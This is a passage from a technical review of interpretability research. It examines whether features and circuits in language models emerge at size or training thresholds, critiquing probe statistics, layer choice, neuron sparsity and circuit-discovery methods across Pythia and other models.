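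The tables in the metacognition study suggest an imbalance of this kind, although in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues report 400 examples per state, with a fifth of them, or 80, held back for testing. But every layer-by-layer accuracy they list for Qwen3-235B and for Meta's Llama-4-Scout, a fifth model in the study, is a multiple of one seventh, which is what a test set of about seven prompts would produce. If the test sets were that small, the perfect scores at 235B are weak evidence, since a probe with a true accuracy of 0.80 would get all seven right about 21% of the time. The "below-chance" score of 0.43 that they highlight in Llama-4-Scout would be three right out of seven.

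The choice of layer can distort the curve as well. If a feature forms at a different depth in each model, then probing the same layer everywhere measures its location as well as its strength. Audience expertise shows how much this can matter:

| Audience expertise, probe accuracy | 0.6B | 14B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 (layer 5 in the 14B model) | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Best layer | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

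At layer 6, the feature seems to strengthen as models grow and then almost vanish in the largest one. But it reaches 1.00 by layer 21 in that model, subject to the doubt about seven prompts. Comparing layers at the same relative depth is better but not always enough, because the peak's relative depth can change too. In the 14B model, most of the states peak at layers 4–6 out of 40, while audience expertise peaks much later.

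Taking the best layer avoids that problem but introduces another. Larger models usually have more layers, and the best score tends to rise by chance as more layers are tested. Suppose a feature is absent from every Pythia model and a researcher tests each layer on 80 prompts. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score on average about 0.57 in the 70M model (6 layers), 0.59 in the 160M model (12 layers), 0.61 in the 410M model (24 layers) and 0.62 in the 12B model (36 layers). The absent feature would seem to rise gradually, and with a cutoff of 0.60 it would seem to appear between 160M and 410M. Neighbouring layers are in fact similar, so the real inflation is smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its accuracy on another.

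Li and colleagues picked the best layer from 28 in their smallest model and from 94 in their largest. Luck can't explain accuracies near 1.00 at almost every layer of the 30B model, which they seem to have tested on the full 80 prompts. But it could explain the result for Llama-4-Scout, whose probe for perceived risk scored 1.00 at layer 22 and only 0.57 to 0.71 at the other nine layers listed. With seven prompts and 48 independent layers, guessing alone would produce at least one perfect layer about 31% of the time.

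The low end of the curve is also uncertain. In the table for the 0.6B model, the columns for evaluation awareness and audience expertise are identical at all ten layers listed, even though their best scores differ (0.71 and 0.55). One column is probably a copying error. The study supports the claim that the probes work much better in the 30B model than in the 0.6B model, but it doesn't show where the change happens or how sharp it is.

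### Tipping points under continuous metrics

The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some that remained under a continuous score. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on 12 tasks. They plotted performance against training loss instead of model size.

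Performance improved smoothly from the start on eight of the twelve tasks. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. The three model sizes followed nearly the same curve, which suggests that size matters mainly by lowering the loss.

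For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also used two continuous metrics. The probability given to the right option stayed at chance until about the same loss and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this wasn't progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second score is much better, though both models give the same probabilities whatever the question. They therefore treat 0.75 as the guessing level and count only scores below it as improvement.

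Du and colleagues calculated the Brier score that guessing would give on each of the four tasks in the LaMDA figure, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the score by the number of options. Only the largest model beat guessing. The scores did improve smoothly with scale, but much of that improvement may reflect models becoming less overconfident rather than better at the tasks. Wei and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern in three multiple-choice tasks, where the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together and separated only at a certain scale.

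This is a good reply to the strong version of the mirage argument, but it covers less than a reader of the abstract would expect. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics on only two of the four tasks. They scored the maths problems by exact match on the final answer, the kind of metric that can create a jump. They also found a change of slope, with performance climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2. Whether that counts as threshold emergence depends on how sharply the definition requires the curve to rise after the bend.

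The result is harder to apply to features because Du and colleagues measured only behaviour. A model can know the answers to MMLU questions and still score 25% if it can't match them to the letters A to D. Its knowledge could grow steadily while the probability of the right letter stays flat, and a probe might detect that growth. A feature could also appear abruptly but affect the output only slightly at first.

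The value of 2.2 doesn't transfer either, since loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. Pythia-410M's loss of 2.17 on the Pile doesn't mean it has passed the same point. The warning about guessing levels still applies. A probe's cross-entropy can improve just because its predictions become less extreme. The separation d avoids this problem because it compares positive examples with negative ones and is zero when the probe can't distinguish them. A probe trained on shuffled labels shows how large d can be by chance.

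### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities as capabilities that appear suddenly, then presents the suddenness as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts Du and colleagues with Schaeffer and colleagues, and argues that whether a metric reflects mastery of the task matters as well as the metric's form. Exact match is a reasonable choice if a nearly correct answer is useless. A step in the score then reflects a real jump in usefulness, though it may still be a poor guide to what changed inside the model.

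*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and takes them as evidence of a real reorganisation. A single badly chosen metric couldn't easily produce that pattern. But the measures probably overlap, since a model that starts producing longer words is also changing its vocabulary. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

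*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and under a check of the mechanism. It reserves "mechanistically emergent" for cases where the large model works in a qualitatively different way from the small one. Rescoring the same outputs can't show whether this is so, so researchers have to look inside models of different sizes. A smooth score wouldn't rule out a new mechanism, because a circuit that is new in the larger model may at first improve only a few predictions.

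## Probing for the same features in Pythia models of different sizes

Two groups of researchers have trained probes for the same features in Pythia models of several sizes. One group measured how many neurons a probe needs to read a feature, and found that for many features this number hardly changes with model size. The other followed a single feature that seems to be missing at 410 million parameters and present at 1 billion.

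### How many neurons it takes to read a feature

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven Pythia models from the less uniform v0 release, with 70M to 6.9B parameters. They looked for over 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, the grammatical role of a word and the occupation of a named person.

Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons, the units in the feed-forward part of each layer. The 70M model has 12,288 of them and the 6.9B model has 524,288. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k neurons from one layer, so with k = 1 it amounts to a cut-off on a single neuron's activation. Because testing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, they first kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They then trained a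 probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained, repeating this to reduce k from 256 to 1.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the feature) and recall (the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect probe has an F1 score of 1, but the score for guessing depends on how common the feature is in the dataset. A probe that flags every example scores 0.20 if 11% of the examples have the feature, as in the programming-language data, and 0.67 if half of them do, as in the data on political parties. We can therefore use F1 to track one feature across model sizes, but comparing two features by their F1 may mean little.

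On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same performance. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed between 70M and 6.9B, and for some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons. Individual features did not all follow the average trend. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, some seemed to split into finer features, and many either stayed the same or, as Gurnee and colleagues put it, appeared "somewhat randomly".

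They explain the late arrivals with the quantization model, in which small models already have the most useful features and larger ones add rarer ones. This fits the results for facts about people, but it doesn't explain the cases that look random. Those may be due to chance, since they had only one training run per size. They also reported results from each model's best layer, which slightly favours the deeper models.

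### When a feature has no neuron of its own

If no single neuron detects a feature until the 1B model, the feature has become concentrated in one neuron at that size. It may already be readable from many neurons in a smaller model, so this result doesn't show that the feature emerges at a threshold.

Suppose the 1B model spreads its sarcasm feature evenly over 100 neurons. Each neuron separates sarcastic from non-sarcastic passages by 0.25 standard deviations, and their noise is independent. Adding up all 100 gives a separation of 0.25 × √100 = 2.5. In the 7B model, one neuron has a separation of 2.5 by itself. A single-neuron probe would then have an AUROC of 0.57 in the 1B model and 0.96 in the 7B model, while a probe on all the neurons would score at least 0.96 in both. The single-neuron score would rise only because the feature became more concentrated.

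Gurnee and colleagues found cases of this spreading. In one layer, three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. None of them was a reliable detector, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. In an extreme case, probes for whether a factual statement was false did poorly with few neurons and kept improving up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90%. A search for a single "falsehood neuron" would therefore have found nothing. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these probes detected something like surprise at an unexpected ending.

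Even randomly chosen neurons contain a lot of information about a feature. Averaged over all the models and features, the best single neuron had an F1 of 0.83, and eight neurons picked at random had 0.76. The random neurons' score is probably inflated, because the filter had already removed the least useful neurons. Still, the gap is small enough that failing to find a neuron for a feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

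The one-neuron score can also fall while the representation gets better. Gurnee and colleagues suggest how this could happen with text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all of it, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. If half of the capitalised tokens are abbreviations, the scores might be:

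| Neurons the probe uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: one general neuron | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Large model: abbreviation neuron only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Large model: all three neurons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The feature seems to weaken as the model grows when the probe uses one neuron (k = 1), but it improves when the probe uses three (k = 3). High precision with low recall is a warning sign, because it means the neuron detects only part of the feature, though it detects that part very well.

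The capital-letters case is a conjecture, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't trace a neuron splitting from one model size to the next. They did find neurons in one model that responded to athletes in particular sports, which is what splitting would produce. A probe for "athlete" would need several of them. A researcher can distinguish splitting from superposition by checking whether the neurons fire on different examples. If the feature has split, only the baseball neuron should fire on a baseball player, whereas neurons that share a feature in superposition would fire together. The labels also need care, because on a wider sample of text the sport neurons responded to anything about their sport, except for the "hockey" neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

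Ablating single neurons has a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on French text in models of different sizes. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the loss on French by about 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and others probably do much of the same work, so the smaller effect doesn't show that it represents French more weakly.

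### Remembering which task goes with which name

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied whether a model keeps track of pairs listed in its prompt. Each prompt gives some names and a one-word task for each, then a block of distracting tokens, and then a query such as "The task for baker is:". The pairs change at random from one prompt to the next, so knowing about bakers doesn't help the model answer. Researchers call the link between an item and its attribute a binding.

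There are 25 possible tasks, so random guessing has an accuracy of 0.04. Ravulapalli and Chadha use a stricter baseline of 0.167, or one in six. The prompt contains six pairs, and a probe would reach this accuracy if it could detect which six tasks were listed but not which one belonged to the baker. Their main probe reads the activations at the last token of the query, in the middle layer of each model.

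They ran this probe on checkpoints of five Pythia sizes, leaving out the 2.8B model because some of its checkpoints had identical weights. In the 160M and 410M models, accuracy had no significant trend during training and ended close to the baseline or below it. In the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, accuracy rose and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. The rank correlation between accuracy and training step was −0.24 at 160M, 0.47 at 410M, 0.89 at 1B, 1.00 at 1.4B and 0.96 at 6.9B. A correlation of 1.00 means that accuracy rose from each checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't measure how much.

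This looks like threshold emergence across sizes, with a rise during training in every model above the threshold. Accuracy probably doesn't exaggerate the jump much, even though it counts only the probe's top choice. Suppose the probe's scores for the 25 tasks follow bell curves of equal width, with the correct task's curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. As accuracy rises from 0.15 to 0.68, d, which is a continuous measure, roughly triples from about 0.8 to about 2.5.

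### Does the threshold hold up?

The fixed middle layer is a more serious worry, since binding may be easiest to read at a different depth in small models. The same group's earlier experiment in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) allows a check, because they chose the layer on one set of prompts and tested it on another. They used eight pairs instead of six, so the baseline was 0.125. They also kept the list fixed and asked about each name in turn, so a probe that detected only which tasks were listed, or which came last, would stay at the baseline.

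| | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy of the model's own answer | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Depth of the chosen layers | 58–88% | 75% | 46–50% | 53–56% | 56–59% |

The middle layer suits the larger models better. But the 410M model still scored low when the layer was chosen specifically for it, so the fixed layer can't be the whole reason for its low score.

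The results in the table count against a threshold at 1B. Here the 1B model is closer to the 410M model than to the 1.4B model, and the 6.9B model does much worse than the 1.4B one. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because this list was longer and the distracting text may have been harder. But they show that the size at which binding "appears" depends on the test's difficulty. The jump is between 410M and 1B in the six-pair results, while the largest jump in the eight-pair results is between 1B and 1.4B.

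Size alone may not explain either jump. The 1B model is wider but shallower than the 410M model, and it differs from the 1.4B model in depth, attention heads and number format. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested two models of the same size from other families, each with 1.3 billion parameters, and the probe scored 0.35 on GPT-Neo and 0.75 on OPT.

The 410M model may also have a weak version of the feature. In the eight-pair experiment, the final probe was trained on 400 prompts for 25 tasks, or 16 per task, in a space of 1,024 dimensions. With so little data, it could easily miss a weak signal. Training the 410M probe on many more prompts would be an easy way to check. A positive control would also help, such as a probe for the name in the query, which the model has just read.

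Ravulapalli and Chadha had a second implementation written with separate code, and its results only weakly support the contrast between sizes. In the 1.4B model, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own grew by 0.179 for every tenfold increase in training, with a 95% interval of 0.126 to 0.279. In the 410M model, the gap grew by 0.058, which was not significant, but the interval of −0.051 to 0.143 overlaps the one for the 1.4B model. The second implementation's probe also read the binding in the finished 1.4B model with 97% accuracy, compared with about 70% in the main experiment, so the feature's measured strength evidently depends heavily on the setup.

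Ravulapalli and Chadha also list results for a second model family, OLMo-2, but they don't count them as reproducible. They warn that the code that produced these results is missing from their release, so nobody can check how the layers were chosen or the prompts built. Even taken at face value, the results wouldn't support a simple size effect, because the 1B model ends at 2.33 times the baseline and the 13B model at 1.58 times. The 7B run covers only the first 34 billion tokens of training.

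### What the model does with the binding

At 410M, the probe and the model's own answers both scored at the baseline, so there was no sign of a hidden ability. At 1.4B, the probe was right 71% of the time and the model 26%. This gap could mean that the model has the binding and then loses it before the output, but the two scores alone don't establish that.

Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why this doesn't follow. A model answers with the highest-scoring option, and the other scores can contain information that the answer doesn't show. In their example, a model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers A, but anyone who sees both scores can work out the right answer. Behaviour can therefore stay the same while a feature's influence on the scores grows.

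They tested this on the 1.4B model by training one decoder on the final layer's activations and another on the scores of the 25 tasks. They detected no advantage for the activations on the fully trained model's errors. The correct task also ranked second more often by the end of training, in 43 of 193 errors compared with 12 of 232 at step 1,000.

They also tried to correct errors by pushing the activations towards a chosen task. At step 8,000, pushing the 1.4B model towards the correct task fixed 239 of 298 errors, but pushing it towards the probe's choice fixed only 56. By the end of training, the figures were 241 and 174 out of 271, while a random push of the same size fixed 21. So the later layers could already act on a binding early in training, when the probe was usually a poor guide to which binding to insert. These results don't prove that the unmodified model relies on the direction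 the probe found, but they do show that the probe can become able to read a binding at a very different point in training from when inserting that binding can change the answer.

### What a probe's score can show

A probe may score well because of what it learned in its own training rather than because of what is in the representations it reads. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave every word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "run" always 4. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as the score on the real parts of speech minus the score on the random labels.

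On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have memorised nearly everything. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the random labels (26.0 points against 31.4). This is perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

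The same thing could happen between model sizes. A probe on Pythia-6.9B's activations has eight times as many inputs as one on Pythia-70M's, so it can memorise more. If its real accuracy rose from 80% to 88% while its control accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, selectivity would fall from 20 to 13 percentage points despite the apparent gain. Each model size therefore needs its own control. Sparse probes are less prone to this problem, since a probe with one neuron can memorise very little. The binding experiments avoid it by drawing new pairs for every prompt.

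Critics of control tasks object that random labels don't guarantee that the activations lack the information, because activations that identify a word also determine its label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, a measure that penalizes complex probes. Researchers still use control tasks, but they now tend to design them around the shortcut a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of the controls shuffled the real labels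 among states at the same position.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, raise a problem that remains even if the probe memorises nothing. A wide enough network combines its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property, even if the network is untrained. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 output features. To distinguish this from a learned representation, they ran the prediction backwards, from the variables to the activations. At large widths, the variables explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's activations, compared with 99% in a network trained, with a penalty on large weights, to report the variables.

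Probe accuracy can rise with model size partly because wider models give the probe more activations to combine. Pythia includes an untrained checkpoint for each size, so a researcher can easily run the same probe on those checkpoints and see how much of the rise appears without training.

The backward test can also show the opposite trend from the probe. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a family of image models, for the positions of objects in drawn scenes. The probe predicted 0.855 of the variation in position in the smallest version they tested and 0.914 in the largest. In the backward test, the share of the activations' variation that position explained fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Both are reasonable measures of how strongly a model represents position, so whether the representation appears to strengthen with size can depend on which one is used. The fall may only mean that larger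 models also represent many other things. Whether language models behave the same way is an open question.

In their third test, they trained a probe on one drawing style and used it on another. The equivalent for text is a change of wording, and the decoder experiment on Pythia-1.4B included one because its training and test prompts used different templates. On prompts the finished model got wrong, the final-layer decoder picked the right task only 14% of the time, no better than the one-in-six baseline. That decoder had just 20 training examples per task, and errors are the hardest cases. But the result leaves open how much of the binding feature that "appears" by 1.4B is a general record of which task goes with which name, and how much is specific to one prompt wording.

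## Circuits for four tasks across Pythia sizes and checkpoints

A probe can detect a feature that the model never uses. Circuit analysis is less prone to this problem, because researchers test a circuit by corrupting the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour survives. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of the Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B. For the 6.9B and 12B models they tracked only behaviour, because finding circuits would have taken too much computation.

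### Four tasks and their scores

They chose four tasks that researchers had already studied in other models and that even small models can learn.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary" over "John" | Difference in logits |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he" over "she" | Difference in logits |
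| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33–99 over 00–32 | Difference in total probability |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are" over "is" | Difference in total probability |

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Logit difference and probability difference are both continuous, so neither creates a jump the way exact match does, but they produce curves of different shapes. Suppose "are" and "is" take nearly all the probability, and the logit difference between them rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1. The probability difference is then 0, 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.96. Most of the rise comes in the first two steps, and near the top, models with quite different logit differences have nearly the same probability difference.

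Every model except the 70M one ended training with about the same score on each task, and the 70M model never learned indirect object identification. Tigges and colleagues point out that the scores are similar because they chose simple tasks. The study can therefore show when models of different sizes acquire a skill they share, but it is much less informative about skills that only large models have.

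### From connections to circuits

These circuits consist of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each connection carries the output of one part to a later one. Each prompt has a corrupted version with a different right answer. In the first task, the corrupted version has Mary giving the drink, so the right answer becomes "John".

The direct way to test a connection is to run the normal prompt, replace only that connection's value with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much the score changes. The 410M model has about 80,000 connections, so testing each one at 154 checkpoints would take about 12 million runs for a single pair of prompts. Tigges and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), an approximation from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

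The plain version, EAP, runs both prompts and records the output of every part. It also computes a gradient, which tells how steeply the score L changes as the input to a later part changes. For a connection from part u to part v, the estimated effect is

effect(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ is u's output on the normal prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient at v's input. If u's output were a single number that rose by 3, and L fell by 0.4 for each unit of that rise, the estimated effect would be −1.2. A few runs give these estimates for all connections at once, whatever the size of the model.

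The gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the normal prompt. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP underestimates important connections when the loss is flat there. If a model already assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, a small change may not affect the loss, although a large one would flip the answer.

EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts. If e and e′ are the vectors that represent the normal and corrupted prompts at the model's input, the average, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes it for whole components, is

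(1/m) Σ ∇L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 0 to m − 1

With m = 5, the blends are 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% normal. Suppose the gradients there are −0.2, −0.8, −0.7, −0.2 and −0.1, and the gradient at the normal prompt is 0. EAP would give the connection an effect of zero. EAP-IG averages the five gradients to −0.4 and again gets −1.2. This probably matters for comparisons across sizes and checkpoints, since plain EAP would miss the most in the models whose predictions are most certain.

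Tigges and colleagues then ranked the connections by the absolute size of their effects. They looked for the smallest top group that kept at least 80% of the full model's score when all other connections carried corrupted values. Researchers call this property faithfulness. For example, if the full model's logit for "Mary" is 4.0 higher than for the alternative, the circuit's must be at least 3.2 higher. They first searched circuit sizes from one connection to 5% of the total.

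### When the heads appear

Four kinds of attention head turned out to matter for indirect object identification and greater-than:

| Head | What it does | Training tokens at onset |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | After "A B … A", raises the score of B | Soon after 2 billion in most models |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | About the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the right name to the output | 2–8 billion |
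| Copy-suppression | Lowers a repeated word that the model is about to predict | A similar period, at varying speeds |

Performance on greater-than began to rise just after the induction heads appeared. Performance on indirect object identification rose together with the name-mover heads or shortly after them. The onsets came at similar token counts in all the models. However, Pythia's checkpoints in this period fall at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so the onsets in two models could differ by nearly a factor of two and still first appear at the same checkpoint.

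The result for induction heads repeats one from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied 34 models and found that these heads form abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before then, the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) easier to predict than the 50th. Afterwards, it was about 0.4 nats easier at nearly every model size. This similarity doesn't mean that models of all sizes use earlier text equally well, because larger models predict both tokens better.

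One-layer models were the exception. They never formed induction heads, because the mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the one before it, and the second uses those marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design to let a head look at a blend of each token and its predecessor, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. So there is a threshold between one layer and two, with a known cause, and every Pythia model is above it.

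There is less evidence for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 training checkpoints for them and removed attention heads only in the small models.

### Sharp in training, nearly flat in size

A feature can therefore appear at a threshold during training without appearing at a threshold in model size. Induction heads go from absent to present in a small part of training, but once a model has two layers, its size makes little difference to when that happens. How sharp the change looks also depends on the scale of the graph. A window of 2.5 billion tokens is under 1% of a Pythia run, but it covers about 1,200 training steps, and a researcher who saved every step might well see a gradual climb.

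Sharp onsets during training can also create a false threshold in model size. Suppose name-mover heads form at 3 billion tokens in the 410M model and at 5 billion in the 160M model. A researcher who compares the two models at 4 billion tokens will find the heads only in the larger one, but at 10 billion tokens will find them in both.

Larger models don't always learn a task earlier, either. On indirect object identification, the 410M to 2.8B models learned fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned only about as fast as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how fast heads can form, even in large models. Such a limit could explain why learning stops speeding up with size, but not why it slows down, and they have no head measurements for the 6.9B and 12B models. The slowdown could come from these two models' low learning rate, their different initialisation,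 or chance.

Independent work provides some support for the idea that training data determines the timing of learning. Michaelov and colleagues ran their analysis on nine extra seeds of each Pythia size up to 410M and found almost identical curves after the first ten steps. They also trained small models of three different architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, these models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. But the predictions cover tens of thousands of ordinary words, so one circuit could form late without changing them noticeably.

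Tigges and colleagues see their result as evidence for the quantization model. All Pythia models are trained on the same text, so they should learn the most useful skills at the same time, and size should affect only how many more they learn. A 160M model can learn all four tasks, so they are among the early skills and provide little evidence about rare features.

### The algorithm stays while the heads change

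In the 160M model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost its function near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it over. Performance stayed steady through these changes.

To find out whether the method for solving the task also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the final 160M circuit for indirect object identification by hand. In the first of its three steps, induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads then use this to steer the name-mover heads' attention away from "John". Finally, the name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

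For each step, they measured how much of the effect came from heads of the expected type. They disrupted those heads and divided the damage by the damage from disrupting all heads that could act at that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. These shares stayed level across checkpoints and were also high in the other models up to 2.8B. The larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current word, but the 160M model didn't.

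This is decent evidence that the same algorithm recurs across sizes, at least for one task. The evidence is weakened by the fact that a share of 50% leaves half of a step to unclassified heads. The measurements also begin only once every type of head has appeared in the circuit, so they can't show whether a model solved the task differently before then.

### What the onset curves leave out

Tigges and colleagues drew the onset curves by scoring each head in a circuit on how well it did a particular job, adding up the scores, and normalising the total across checkpoints. Suppose the 160M circuit has two name-mover heads that score 0.5 each and the 2.8B circuit has ten that score 0.8 each. The totals are 1 and 8, but if we divide each model's curve by its own peak, both reach 1. Curves normalised this way can show when a component appears but not whether it is stronger in larger models, which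 is half of what a dose-response check needs.

The total can also hide changes in individual heads. Successor scores fell late in training, but performance on the greater-than task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been contributing, each with more effect on the output.

Two of the four scores also contain a cut-off. The name-mover score is the share of names that a head would put among the model's top five tokens if it attended to them perfectly, so a head that moves a name from 500th place to sixth gets no credit. The successor score counts only cases where the right successor ranks above every other candidate. The induction score is an average amount of attention with no cut-off, so the induction onset is the most reliable of the four.

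Whether the method detects a head also depends on how well the model does the task. At a checkpoint where the model prefers "Mary" by only 0.05 logits, a circuit has to reach just 0.04, and with 70 prompts it could do that by chance. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from such checkpoints are generally not meaningful. A head that could already copy names might be missing from the circuit, and its score wouldn't count. So the finding that heads appear along with the behaviour, or just before it, is partly a result of the method. Olsson and colleagues avoided this by scoring every head, whether or not it belonged to a circuit.

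### Circuits that look different and work alike

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits can work the same way, even within a single model. They used a copying task of the kind induction heads solve. The model sees five words, a target, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and should then produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the Pile, plus a mixed control, and took three samples of each. With five Pythia sizes from 70M to 1.4B, this gave 75 circuits.

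The circuits came from ACDC, a slower method that removes connections if doing so barely changes the output. Low-frequency words gave different circuits from high-frequency words, and larger ones in every model except the 70M. But two circuits from the same frequency band also differed a lot. In the 1.4B model, such pairs shared on average 39% of their combined connections, yet a circuit worked about as well on another sample's test prompts as on its own. In every model above 70M, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

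Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. When a model has several routes to the same answer, a pruning method has to keep one, and small chance differences determine which. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In these models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

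The 70M model got only 30–67% of the copying prompts right, compared with at least 93% for the other models. Bayat Makou and colleagues left it out of the estimate for the shared connections because the result was unstable. This is a problem for studying thresholds, because these methods work worst at the model sizes where a skill is only just present.

Their results also bear on the finding by Tigges and colleagues that circuits grow with model size. The copying-circuit sizes below come from multiplying the average share of connections kept by the total:

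| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections in the whole model | 1,324 | 11,467 | 80,581 | 10,009 | 80,581 |
| Connections in a copying circuit | 410 | 1,410 | 3,550 | 910 | 2,260 |
| Connections in a subject–verb agreement circuit | 30 | 99 | 133 | 151 | 386 |
| Overlap of two copying circuits from the same band | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| EAP-IG circuit needed for half the model's accuracy, relative to ACDC's | 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 3× | 5× |

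Agreement circuits grow with each increase in model size, but the copying circuit is about a quarter as large in the 1B model as in the 410M model, probably because the 1B model has fewer layers and heads. The sizes in both rows are imprecise because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each model, and moving the cut-off by one increment changed the copying circuit's size two- or threefold.

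The last row is a bigger problem for the earlier study, which relied on EAP-IG. On the copying task, EAP-IG needed more and more surplus connections as models grew. If the same holds for the four tasks, circuits would seem to grow with model size even if the necessary part stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues counted heads and feed-forward blocks instead of connections, so the effect on their numbers may be smaller. Their correlations between model size and circuit size were 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for indirect object identification and agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in their range, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for greater-than does.

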